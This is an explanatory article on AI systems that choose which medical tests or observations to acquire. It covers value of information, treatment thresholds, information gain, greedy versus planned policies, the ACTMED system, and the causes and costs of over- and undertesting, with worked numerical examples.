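# Risks when AI systems choose what information to gather about a case

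## What it means for an AI system to choose its own evidence

Most AI systems that judge individual cases work from a file that somebody else has already put together. A hospital's model receives a patient's age, symptoms, blood results and scans, and returns the probability of a disease. A tax authority's model receives a return and produces a risk score. Other systems build the file themselves. They start with very little, ask a question or order a test, and then use the result to either look further or give a judgement. Such a system's acquisition policy is the rule it uses to decide what to observe next and when to stop. Engineers can write that rule by hand, or a system can learn it from data.

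*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023) gives a simplified example. A patient arrives at a hospital, and the doctor knows only that the patient has chest pain. The doctor orders a $100 blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. After seeing the result, the doctor orders a coronary angiogram, an invasive procedure in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart's arteries and injects dye to make them visible on X-ray. The doctor then diagnoses whether the patient has had a heart attack.

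In this example, a model that classifies completed files is used only at the last step, when both results are available. A system that chooses its own evidence also handles the earlier steps, so it might order the angiogram immediately or send the patient home after the blood test.

### The acquisition loop

Computer scientists call this task active feature acquisition. The system chooses which facts ("features") to observe about one case, at a cost, in order to judge that case. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) describes the general form. At each step, the system has a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible answers and for the results of the remaining tests. Its policy then picks either an observation that is still available and within budget, or the option to stop. If the policy picks a troponin test, a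 nurse draws blood, the laboratory returns a number, and the system updates its belief. The policy then picks again from the remaining options. When it picks "stop", a predictor turns the current belief into a judgement.

The policy and the predictor are often separate pieces of software. A predictor that interprets evidence very well can therefore be paired with a policy that collects the wrong evidence, and testing the predictor on completed files would not reveal the problem.

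The loop involves a trade-off between the burden of gathering evidence and the harm of being wrong. Gathering evidence takes money and time, and sometimes causes injury. Von Kleist and colleagues note that an angiogram can cause bleeding, infection or low blood pressure. *CT or Invasive Coronary Angiography in Stable Chest Pain* (DISCHARGE Trial Group, 2022) compared the angiogram with a CT scan as the first test for patients with stable chest pain, a less urgent group than emergency arrivals. Major procedure-related complications occurred in 1.9% of the patients who started with the angiogram and 0.5% of those who started with CT, according to the figures in *Coronary computed tomography angiography for clinical practice* (Yoshida, Tanabe and colleagues, 2024). Being wrong can mean sending someone home with an untreated heart attack or treating a healthy person for one.

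The usual way to combine the two, as Aronsson and colleagues write it, is to look for the policy and predictor that minimise the average, over all cases, of

loss from the final judgement + α × total cost of the observations.

α sets how heavily cost weighs against accuracy. A high α makes the system stop early, and at α = 0 only a fixed budget per case limits it. Someone has to choose α, which Aronsson and colleagues concede can be unintuitive, and decide what counts as a cost. *ED-Copilot* (2024), which presents a policy for emergency departments, counts the time that laboratory tests take. *GraphDx* (2026), a framework for diagnosis with language models, counts US dollars, and its developers had another language model estimate the price of each test. Neither measure includes medical harm from a test, such as a bleed after an angiogram, so a system can keep its measured costs low and still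 expose patients to that harm.

### How a test result changes the belief

The updating step uses three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative. Prevalence is the share of the whole group who have the condition, and it is the starting belief about a patient when nothing else is known about them.

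*The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues, 2026) tabulates studies of ruling out a heart attack when the first blood sample contains very little troponin. In one of those studies, Body and colleagues (2016) applied a threshold of 5 nanograms per litre to 1,282 patients, of whom 213 (16.6%) were having a heart attack. The test had a sensitivity of 98.1%, and 43.7% of the patients fell below the threshold.

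The rest follows by arithmetic. About 560 patients had a low result, and 4 of them were having a heart attack. About 722 had a higher result, and 209 of them were. Specificity was therefore only about 52%, since the test cleared 556 of the 1,069 patients without a heart attack. For a patient who started at 16.6%, a low result brings the probability down to 0.7%, and a higher one takes it up to 29%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. It divides the probability of having the condition and getting this result by the probability of getting this result at all:

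(0.981 × 0.166) ÷ (0.981 × 0.166 + 0.48 × 0.834) ≈ 0.29.

The probability of a heart attack before the test matters a great deal. In another study in the same review, only 3.6% of patients had a heart attack. If the test had the same sensitivity and specificity in such a group, a higher result would raise the probability to about 7%. The same troponin result could then justify an angiogram in one hospital but not in the other. Part of the problem is that troponin also rises for other reasons, including sepsis, heart failure and a clot in the lungs.

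So a low troponin result can end the search, while a result that leaves the probability at 29% is inconclusive and gives a reason to make another observation. Hospital protocols allow for inconclusive results. The European Society of Cardiology's one-hour pathway compares two blood samples and sorts patients into "rule out", "rule in" and "observe". In one validation study of 1,320 patients, the pathway put 24.1% in the "observe" group. Current guidelines endorse a further sample at three hours for these patients, and possibly a scan.

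Doctors do not always follow the sequence in the textbook example either. *Invasive Coronary Angiography after Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* followed 16,974 people who came to public hospitals in Western Australia with chest pain. Of the 1,546 who had an angiogram within 90 days, 36.6% had a normal troponin result and 3.8% had no troponin test. Men were twice as likely as women to have the procedure (12.3% against 6.1%). Some of the angiograms after normal blood tests were surely sensible, because doctors also weigh the patient's history and heart tracing. But the figures show that clinicians also have an acquisition policy, which is unwritten and depends on more than the recorded results. Any system that learns from hospital records learns from data collected under that policy.

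### Choosing facts, choosing examples and giving advice

Active feature acquisition is easy to confuse with active learning, which means choosing which examples to have labelled in order to train a model more cheaply. For example, if a hospital has 100,000 heart tracings without diagnoses and can pay a cardiologist to read 1,000 of them, an active learning system picks the 1,000 from which the model would learn most. *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (2023) distinguishes active learning, in which the system requests the correct answer from an expert during training, from active feature acquisition, in which it requests a missing fact about the current case when making a judgement.

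The two also differ in who benefits. The troponin test is for the patient being tested, whereas a label on an old tracing improves the model for later patients. Some methods fall in between. Aronsson and colleagues describe a variant that acquires missing facts about training examples, assuming that every fact will be available once the model is in use. Recent work such as *Measure Less, Know More* (2026) still distinguishes choosing features from choosing samples.

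Active feature acquisition also differs from ordinary feature selection, in which designers pick one fixed set of features for every case. Choosing case by case helps most when one feature shows which other feature matters. Aronsson and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a single feature indicates which one of many others is relevant. An adaptive policy needs only those two features, while a fixed set would have to include them all.

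Other systems only advise. *ED-Copilot* suggests the next group of laboratory tests to emergency staff, who decide whether to order them. The mathematics is the same as in a system that orders tests itself, but clinicians can refuse a suggestion or add a test that the system never proposed, so the evidence reflects both the system's policy and theirs. How much protection this gives depends on how often clinicians depart from the advice, since a doctor who accepts every suggestion is in effect letting the system choose.

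### The kinds of system

The oldest kind of system in routine use that chooses its own evidence is the reflex-testing rule, an if-then rule under which a laboratory runs a second test on a blood sample depending on the first result. *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols* (McDermott, Dighe and colleagues, 2023) describes a common example, in which the laboratory measures thyroid-stimulating hormone first and adds a thyroid hormone test if the level is high.

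Rules of this sort can be elaborate. *Intelligent Liver Function Testing (iLFT)* (Nobes, Leith and colleagues, 2024) describes a pathway that the National Health Service in Tayside, Scotland, introduced across its general practices in August 2018. A family doctor requests the test and enters a few details such as alcohol intake. The laboratory runs a basic liver panel, and software adds further tests according to rules that specialists wrote. For example, a mildly raised bilirubin triggers two more measurements, while a level above 60 micromoles per litre triggers a full screen for causes of liver disease. The software then returns one or more of 33 prepared conclusions with a management plan.

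Over the first three years doctors used the pathway 11,043 times, and 73.3% of those requests led to the full screen. That share was high partly because many doctors requested the pathway for patients who already had an abnormal result, which raised the prevalence of abnormalities among those tested. Nobes and colleagues expect the share to fall as more doctors use the pathway as a first test. A fixed rule has the great advantage that anyone can read it and see why a test took place, but the people who write it have to foresee every situation.

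McDermott and colleagues tried to get past that limit by training a model to decide when a routine blood count should lead to a test for ferritin, a marker of the body's iron stores. They used 288,427 blood counts from a Boston hospital and its health centres, 12.2% of which had a ferritin test at the same time or within 30 days. The most sensitive simple rule they tried picked out 51% of the cases in which clinicians had ordered ferritin, with a specificity of 63%. At the same sensitivity, the model reached a specificity of about 80%. These figures measure agreement with clinicians' orders, not whether patients needed the test. When pathologists reviewed 40 cases in which the model and the clinicians strongly disagreed, they often sided with the model, and some missing orders looked like oversights. That is encouraging for the model, but it also shows that the clinicians' orders it learned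 to predict were imperfect.

A trained acquisition policy learns from the outcome of a whole sequence of choices. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases. One part of the system names the most likely diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, and another part then requests a test or commits to a diagnosis. During training, the researchers withheld each patient's recorded results and revealed them one at a time when the system requested them. They rewarded the system for a correct final diagnosis, taking test costs into account.

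The system learned to rate its confidence through separate training, which worked like a bet. With confidence *c* expressed as a fraction, a correct hypothesis scores log *c* and a wrong one log(1 − *c*), before rescaling. Being wrong at 90% confidence scores about −2.3, while being wrong at 60% scores about −0.9. Calibration matters because an overconfident system will stop gathering evidence too soon. One limitation of the set-up is that the records hold no results for tests the real doctors never ordered. If the system requests one, it is told the test is unavailable and has to choose something else.

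The newest kind is the general-purpose language model that works as an agent and orders tests in free text. It doesn't have to be trained on a particular menu of tests, and it can ask the patient anything and request any examination it can name. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft project, such agents work through published cases step by step. This freedom suits unusual patients but makes the policy much harder to inspect than a page of laboratory rules. Most of these agents have so far worked on simulated patients or old records. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026) reviewed the field in November 2026 and found mainly technical validation and proof-of-concept work, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care.

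In all of these systems, the choice of evidence creates three risks. It can harm the person being examined, by leading to an unnecessary procedure or the omission of a necessary one. It skews the data, because the records contain only what the system chose to observe, and later models learn from those records. It can also make evaluation unreliable, because the system's choices may determine which of its judgements get checked.

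## When another observation is worth its cost

Calling a test unnecessary requires a standard for what it was worth. Decision theory offers one called value of information, which is how much an observation is expected to improve a decision, before subtracting the observation's cost. On this view, a test result is worth something only if somebody might act differently because of it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966.

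### The definition

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write out the definition for language-model agents that can either question a user or act straight away. The agent has a belief *b*, which gives a probability *b*(θ) to each possible state θ of the case, such as ill or well. *U*(θ, *a*) is the utility of taking action *a* in state θ, meaning a number for how good the outcome would be. An agent that acts at once can expect at best

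V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summing over the states θ.

If the agent first makes an observation *q*, result *y* arrives with probability *p*(*y*) and changes the belief to *b*ᵧ. The agent then takes the best action for the new belief. The value of information is what this adds on average:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(bᵧ) − V(b), summing over the results y.

The observation is worth making if VoI(*q*) is larger than its cost. Both have to be in the same units. This is awkward in medicine, where a test costs money and can also injure the patient. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) converts lost health into money at the rate the decision-maker would pay for an extra year of healthy life, then adds the price of the test.

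### The treatment threshold

In medicine the decision is often whether to treat. In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before treatment makes sense, if no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their answer. Benefit is how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it. Harm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. At probability *p*, treatment does more good than harm on average if *p* × benefit is larger than (1 − *p*) × harm, which means that *p* must exceed

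harm ÷ (harm + benefit).

Suppose treating an ill person brings 10 units of benefit and treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm. Treating is then the better choice when the probability of illness is above 1/11, or 9.1%. This threshold is low because failing to treat an ill person is ten times as bad as treating a healthy one.

Suppose the doctor now uses a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill. Of the 100 ill people, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of being ill, or 15.4%. That is above the threshold, so the doctor should treat those who test positive, rather than treating nobody as they should without the test. The gain is 90 × 10 − 495 × 1 = 405 units, or 0.0405 per person tested.

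If only 0.3% are ill, the same test finds 27 of the 30 ill people and gives about 499 healthy people a positive result. Someone who tests positive then has a 5.1% chance of being ill, which is below the threshold. The doctor should therefore treat nobody, whatever the result, and the test has no value. A doctor who treated everyone who tested positive would do 270 units of good and about 499 of harm, a net loss of 0.023 units per person.

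In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added two more thresholds for deciding when to test. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the disease probable enough to treat. By Böttcher and Felder's formulas, the test in this example is useful when the probability of disease is between 0.55% and 48.7%, if the test costs nothing. Any cost narrows this range. For instance, a cost of 0.0405 units raises the lower limit to exactly 1%.

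The thresholds also depend on the patient. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the probability at which treatment is justified. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment. If a patient in the 1% group counts needless treatment as 2 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold becomes 2/12, or 16.7%. The 15.4% probability after a positive result is then too low to justify treatment, so the test has no value for this patient. A system that orders tests without knowing what the patient cares about can't work out what those tests are worth.

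The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the outcomes of treatment are separate quantities, a limit that Djulbegovic and colleagues stress. With a recurrent blood clot, the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, so the formula would count it twice. They propose a different threshold for such cases, which is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents.

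### Good's argument for free evidence

In both groups above, the test either helped or made no difference. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this always holds for free evidence, given certain premises. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson had published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage had given his own proof in 1954.

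The proof is short. A person who acts without looking has to pick one action for all the results that the test might have shown. A person who looks can pick a separate action for each result. Since the second person is free to pick the same action every time, looking can't do worse on average. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts this as a comparison between an average of maxima and the maximum of an average:

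Σ P(result) × max EU(action given result) ≥ max Σ P(result) × EU(action given result).

EU is expected utility, and each maximum is over the available actions. The two sides are equal when the same action is best whatever the result, as with the test at 0.3%.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists the proof's assumptions. The observation must be free and must not affect anything that determines whether the later action succeeds. The decision-maker must update beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Schwarz adds that whoever decides to look must be certain that the person who acts afterwards will be rational in this way. Each of these assumptions can fail for a system that orders medical tests.

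Good limited his conclusion to cases where "the cost is negligible". In the group with 1% prevalence, a test that costs 0.05 units in money and discomfort does more harm than good, because its benefit is only 0.0405 units.

Some tests also change the situation they measure, which von Kleist and colleagues call a direct effect. For example, an angiogram can cause bleeding. In Schwarz's example, reading a plot summary before choosing between a crime novel and a biography spoils the novel by revealing the villain.

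A wrong model is harder to notice. Good's theorem concerns expected utility calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a system assumes a prevalence of 1% in a clinic where it is actually 0.3%. The system calculates that the test is worth 0.0405 per patient and recommends treating everyone who tests positive. In fact, the patients lose 0.023 each, even if the test is free. An error about the test can have the same effect. If prevalence really is 1% but the test's specificity is 90% rather than the assumed 95%, the apparent gain becomes a loss of 0.009. Language models also often don't follow Bayes' rule. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains search agents to seek informative documents, acknowledges this about its own agents.

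Ahmed and Salow argue that an observation may lead to a worse decision even when the observer uses Bayes' rule perfectly. They imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position either way. With or without looking, the observer can bet that the hand is on an odd number or that it is on an even number. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1, so neither is worth buying without looking. If the hand is at 53, a look leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those are even, so the observer bets on "even" and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so it is better not to look. The example depends on the observer not knowing exactly what the look has revealed, and some philosophers deny that this can happen. If it can, an imprecise measurement may mislead a decision-maker who reasons correctly from it.

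The premise about who acts matters most for systems that only order tests or advise on them. Suppose a well-calibrated system orders the free test for the group with 0.3% prevalence, and a doctor treats everyone who tests positive. The system estimates a 5.1% chance of illness after a positive result, which is too low to justify treatment, but the doctor decides, and each patient loses 0.023 on average. To value the test correctly, the system must replace "the best action" in the formula with "what this doctor will do". The value of information can then be negative, and the system may do better not to order the test.

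### Information gain

Many systems choose tests by information gain instead of calculating value of information. Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the answer, whether or not any decision changes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the possible answers. It is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and zero when one is certain. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) credits Howard with distinguishing how much information somebody acquires from how useful it is to a decision-maker.

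The table shows the difference by applying the test from the worked example to people with four different starting probabilities of illness, using the same benefit of 10 and harm of 1.

| Probability before the test | After a negative result | After a positive result | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.03% | 5.1% | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 15.4% | 0.033 | 0.0405 |
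| 9.1% | 1.0% | 64.3% | 0.247 | 0.773 |
| 50% | 9.5% | 94.7% | 0.620 | 0 |

At 0.3%, the test removes about a third of the uncertainty but is worth nothing. The patient in the last row, who has a 50% chance of illness, should get treatment without a test, because even a negative result would leave the chance at 9.5%, just above the treatment threshold. But information gain is highest for this patient, so a system that ranked patients by information gain would test this one first.

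This is why a system rewarded for reducing entropy orders useless tests. Any test whose result is statistically related to the diagnosis reduces entropy on average, so until the system is certain, there is nearly always another test that earns some reward. Subtracting a penalty for each test doesn't solve the problem, because any penalty small enough to allow the useful test at 1%, which gains 0.033 bits, also allows the useless test at 50%, which gains 0.620 bits. The reward also doesn't reflect the stakes, since a bit about a harmless rash counts as much as a bit about a heart attack. It can also mislead when a system estimates it from sparse records.

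*Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out a problem that remains even if the only goal is to name the right diagnosis. With three possible diagnoses, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have lower entropy than 70%, 15% and 15%. A system that minimises entropy would therefore prefer the first set, even though its best guess would be right only 50% of the time instead of 70%. It can be rewarded for ruling out a diagnosis that was already unlikely, without separating the likely ones.

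Information gain has the advantage of needing only probabilities, while value of information also needs someone to put numbers on benefits and harms. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking* also notes that some questioning, such as an exploratory interview, has no particular decision behind it, so value of information doesn't directly apply. But a diagnostic system does serve a decision, and leaving out the stakes amounts to treating all mistakes as equally bad.

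Dong and colleagues tested whether it helps to include the stakes in the decision to ask another question. They mixed a game of guessing among 100 animals, where a right answer earned 1 point, with a game of guessing among 15 diseases, where it earned 10. They also used flight booking and online shopping tasks. The language model, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated the probabilities, simulated the possible answers to each question, and asked a question only if its value exceeded its cost. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and cost. One alternative was to keep asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. That level is the same for an animal as for a disease, so somebody has to retune it whenever the stakes change.

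The model's estimates of value may still be wrong, and in most real settings nobody can check them. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark called Ask2Decide, in which an agent has to make a plan while a simulated person holds some of the facts it needs. Each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could improve the best plan. Researchers can then score the agent's questions without relying on opinion, although such exact values are rarely available in medicine.

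### One step ahead or a whole plan

So far, each calculation has assumed that the decision comes straight after the test. Systems that make this assumption are called greedy or myopic. They score each available test as if it were the last one, run the best one, and repeat. This can work badly when tests are useful only in combination.

*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) gives the clearest example. Two yes-or-no tests each come out "yes" half the time, and the condition is present exactly when they disagree. Either result alone leaves the probability of the condition at 50%, so each test has an information gain of zero, but the two results together show whether the condition is present. With the same benefit of 10 and harm of 1, treating everybody without a test is worth 4.5 units per person, while running both tests and treating only people with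 the condition is worth 5. If each test costs 0.1, running both is still better, at 4.8 units. A greedy system evaluates each test alone, calculates that it would cost 0.1 and gain nothing, and runs neither.

Real tests rarely fit together so neatly, but a milder version of the problem is common, and it changes whether the test is worth using at 0.3% prevalence. Suppose a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A person who tests positive on both has a 49.4% chance of being ill, far above the threshold. Giving the second test only to people who were positive on the first, and treating those who are positive on both, is worth 0.0218 units per person before costs. Only about 5% of people need the second test, so if each test costs 0.01 units, the plan is still worth about 0.011 units per person after costs. The first test is therefore useful for deciding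 who gets the second, even though a positive result on it alone doesn't justify treatment.

A greedy system that uses value of information would never order that first test, but one that uses information gain might, because the test gains 0.010 bits. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* proves that when results are independent of one another given the diagnosis, information gain has diminishing returns, meaning that a test never becomes more informative because another came first. The value of a decision need not have diminishing returns, because one result may fall short of the threshold while two together cross it. Information gain can therefore be better for choosing early tests, though it is a poor way to decide when to stop testing.

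The two-test plan depends on the tests' errors being unrelated. If whatever causes a false positive on the first test also causes one on the second, the second test adds nothing and the plan is worth zero. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence, but warn that real results may be correlated and that manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy separately. They also show that when a doctor treats only after two positive results, the order of the tests affects the expected cost but not the value of the diagnosis. A test that is cheap, harmless and seldom positive should therefore usually come first.

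A greedy policy sometimes does only slightly worse than the best one. In the earlier example, one feature indicates which of *d* others is relevant, so two observations are enough. Norcliffe and colleagues show that a greedy policy never starts with the indicator, because the indicator alone doesn't help predict the answer. The greedy policy needs 3 − 1/*d* observations on average, or 2.9 if there are ten other features.

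The remedy is to plan ahead, but the number of possible plans grows quickly. With 20 available tests, there are 6,840 ways to choose and order three of them, even before counting the different results each test could give. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error over whole sequences, can find combinations that a greedy policy misses. Norcliffe and colleagues note that such systems are hard to train, partly because the reward often comes only at the end. Their method scores each test by averaging over many possible values of the features not yet observed. Aronsson and colleagues consider this kind of averaging a naive approximation to planning because it ignores what the later observations will cost.

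### ACTMED

Whether greedy or planned, these calculations need probabilities for results that nobody has seen yet. One way to get them is to ask a language model. Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, built a system called ACTMED that does this. For every test still available, the language model reads a description of the patient and simulates ten plausible results. It then estimates the probability of disease given each simulated result. ACTMED scores the test by how far these estimates *p*′ lie from the current estimate *p*, averaging over the ten results:

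p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The system recommends the test with the highest score, and a clinician can accept or override it. The real result then goes into the description before the next round.

ACTMED is greedy, and it measures information gain, not value of information. If the model followed Bayes' rule, the average divergence would equal the expected fall in entropy. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues nonetheless got better results with divergence than with entropy. On hepatitis C, for example, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 83.9% with divergence and 77.0% with entropy. The two measures can disagree only if the model's beliefs after the simulated results don't average to its starting belief, which Bayes' rule requires them to do. Either the model's probabilities were inconsistent or ten simulated results were too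 few for the average to match.

The main experiments used three public data sets with about 1,000 patients in total and allowed three tests per patient. Every test had the same cost because realistic costs would have required expert input. The table gives the accuracy with GPT-4o-mini, the smaller of the two main models.

| How the system chose tests | Kidney disease | Hepatitis C | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
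| ACTMED | 99.2% | 82.5% | 56.9% |
| Model picks each test directly | 99.7% | 77.0% | 46.0% |
| Model picks the same three for everyone | 100% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Three tests at random | 98.1% | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| No choice: all results available | 97.5% | 79.3% | 41.7% |

ACTMED has a solid lead on hepatitis C. Kidney disease was so easy to recognise that even choosing tests at random worked well, and two simpler methods slightly beat ACTMED. Its lead on diabetes is less meaningful, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 65% of the patients didn't have diabetes, so a system that never diagnosed it would have been right more often than ACTMED. ACTMED was also barely better at ranking patients by risk. Given one patient with diabetes and one without, it assigned the higher risk to the patient with diabetes 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% when the model picked tests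 directly. Most of its lead in accuracy came from raising fewer false alarms. With the larger GPT-4o, its accuracy on diabetes rose to about 68%.

The bottom row is also relevant to Good's argument, because on diabetes the model did worse with all the results than with three random ones, although the extra results were free. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues suggest that leaving out irrelevant features reduces noise. A reasoner with correct probabilities wouldn't need them left out, because it would give them no weight. A good acquisition policy may work partly by keeping confusing results away from a model that misreads evidence.

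ACTMED can also stop early, when no remaining test is likely to move its estimate far enough towards 50%. With a budget of three tests and the strictest setting, GPT-4o ordered an average of 1.04 tests for kidney disease, 1.69 for diabetes and 2.27 for hepatitis C, with little change in accuracy. But ACTMED's dividing line at 50% makes sense only if a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad. In the worked example, a patient with a 15.4% chance of illness should get treatment, but ACTMED would class that patient as healthy.

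Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed 450 of ACTMED's decisions and judged 94.5% of its choices and risk updates reasonable. The method needs a capable language model, though, because smaller open models didn't simulate results accurately enough. When Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let the models pick tests directly, the models mostly chose the same few for every patient, especially for diabetes. Their choices seemed to depend on which tests are useful in general, and very little on what was still uncertain about the particular patient.

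## Why a system comes to test too much or too little

A policy that correctly valued every observation would not test too much or too little. Real policies also depend on training rewards, old records and commercial contracts, any of which can lead a system to order tests patients don't need or skip tests they do need.

### What counts as overtesting

Overtesting means ordering observations whose expected benefit to the person is smaller than their expected cost and harm, and undertesting means leaving out observations whose expected benefit is larger. Both definitions depend on what the decision-maker could know when deciding.

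Published figures usually rest on a simpler standard. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, a meta-analysis of 15 years of studies, counts a test as overused if a doctor orders it without an accepted medical reason, and as underused if there is such a reason but no order. *An Automated Clinical Laboratory Decision Support System for Test Utilization* puts overuse of laboratory tests at 20.6% and underuse at 44.8%. Such rates depend heavily on how clear a reason each study requires, but they suggest that underuse is at least as common as overuse.

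A test can be worth running even when it produces false positives, which are abnormal results in people without the condition. This was true in the earlier worked example with 1% prevalence, where 495 healthy people tested positive. In overdiagnosis, by contrast, the test correctly finds a real abnormality, but one that would never have harmed the person. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* points out that nobody can tell at the time of diagnosis which abnormalities are harmless, so doctors manage them all alike. Overdiagnosed patients then bear the harms of treatment and can't benefit from it.

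Low-value care covers types of service, including treatments, that have "little to no benefit in that clinical scenario and potential for harm", as Harvard physician Ishani Ganguli puts it in Tradeoffs' *Pain, Fear and Waste* (2022). Researchers have flagged more than 600 such services, including early MRI scans for uncomplicated low back pain. Overtesting, overdiagnosis and overtreatment overlap but can occur separately, as *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis* (Brodersen, 2017) stresses. For instance, an unnecessary test that comes back normal is overtesting without overdiagnosis or overtreatment.

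It is harder to judge a scan that seemed reasonable when the doctor ordered it but found nothing. Suppose the patient had a 1% chance of a serious illness, and the scan and treatment had the same accuracy, benefit and harm as in the worked example. The scan was then worth 0.0405 units before its cost. About 94% of such patients get a negative result, and the doctor then does what they would have done without the scan. The doctor was still right to order every one of these scans if the scan's cost and harm came to less than 0.0405 units, even though someone who looked only at results would call most of them wasted.

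The opposite mistake is to defend a bad test by pointing to the illnesses it found. At 0.3% prevalence, the test found most of the people who were ill, but treating everyone who tested positive still did more harm than good.

*Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care* notes that people may be able to judge an individual testing decision only later, and often not even then. Judging a decision by its expected benefit avoids waiting for the result, but it requires knowing the patient's probability of illness at the time, which is rarely recorded. Groups are easier to judge. If scans of similar patients almost never find anything that changes their care, doctors are probably overtesting that group.

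### How one test leads to others

An unneeded or falsely abnormal test result can set off a chain of further tests and treatments, called a testing cascade. The harm and expense of an unnecessary test include those of everything that follows from it.

Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing*, measured care cascades among 75,275 people aged 66 or older who had a yearly check-up under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They excluded anyone with a recorded symptom or illness that might justify a heart tracing, urine test or thyroid test, but 18.6% still had at least one of these around the time of the visit. The researchers counted related tests, procedures, visits and new diagnoses over the next 90 days, and compared patients who had each test with those who didn't.

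After adjustment for differences between the patients, 6.1 extra events per 100 people were attributed to the heart tracing and 5.4 to the urine test. The events after heart tracings included about 1.9 extra procedures and 1.6 extra imaging tests per 100 people. A tracing cost $23.11 on average, and its cascade added $9.62 per person, not counting hospital stays. Counting only the price of the tracing would therefore underestimate the spending by about 30%.

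People in the comparison group, who had no heart tracing, still had 21.8 such events per 100. Without that group, most ordinary care would look like part of a cascade. The study wasn't randomised, so doctors who order routine tracings may also order more of everything else. The thyroid test led to no extra events, which is some evidence against this. Some of the new diagnoses may also have helped the patient.

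Ordering many tests at once makes a cascade more likely. Suppose a healthy person has 20 tests, each with a specificity of 95%, and the results are independent. The chance that all 20 are normal is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one abnormal result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each test has a 5% chance of giving a healthy person an abnormal result, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 23% with five tests and 40% with ten. Real results are often correlated, which usually means that fewer healthy people have any abnormal result but some have several. With 20 tests, the average is still one false alarm per healthy person, because 20 × 0.05 = 1.

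If the system follows each abnormal result with two more tests of the same specificity, a healthy person gets only about two extra tests on average. If it instead orders another panel of 20, each panel produces one more false alarm on average, which is enough to trigger the next panel.

Hospitals were testing too much long before AI. According to *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery*, batteries of tests before operations became common from the 1960s, and their false positives led to what doctors called "million dollar workups". The practice has continued despite a national campaign against it. Almost half of 69,070 cataract operations in the US veterans' health system followed at least one low-value test.

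### Pressures to test too much

The simplest way to make a system overtest is to grade it on accuracy alone. Suppose a $2,000 test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 90% to 90.5%, and the system's reward is the value *V* of a correct diagnosis minus the cost of testing. The test adds 0.005 × *V* to the expected reward, so the system buys it whenever

V > $2,000 ÷ 0.005 = $400,000.

If the system isn't penalized for the cost of a test, it orders the test however small *V* is, even if the test would raise accuracy by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

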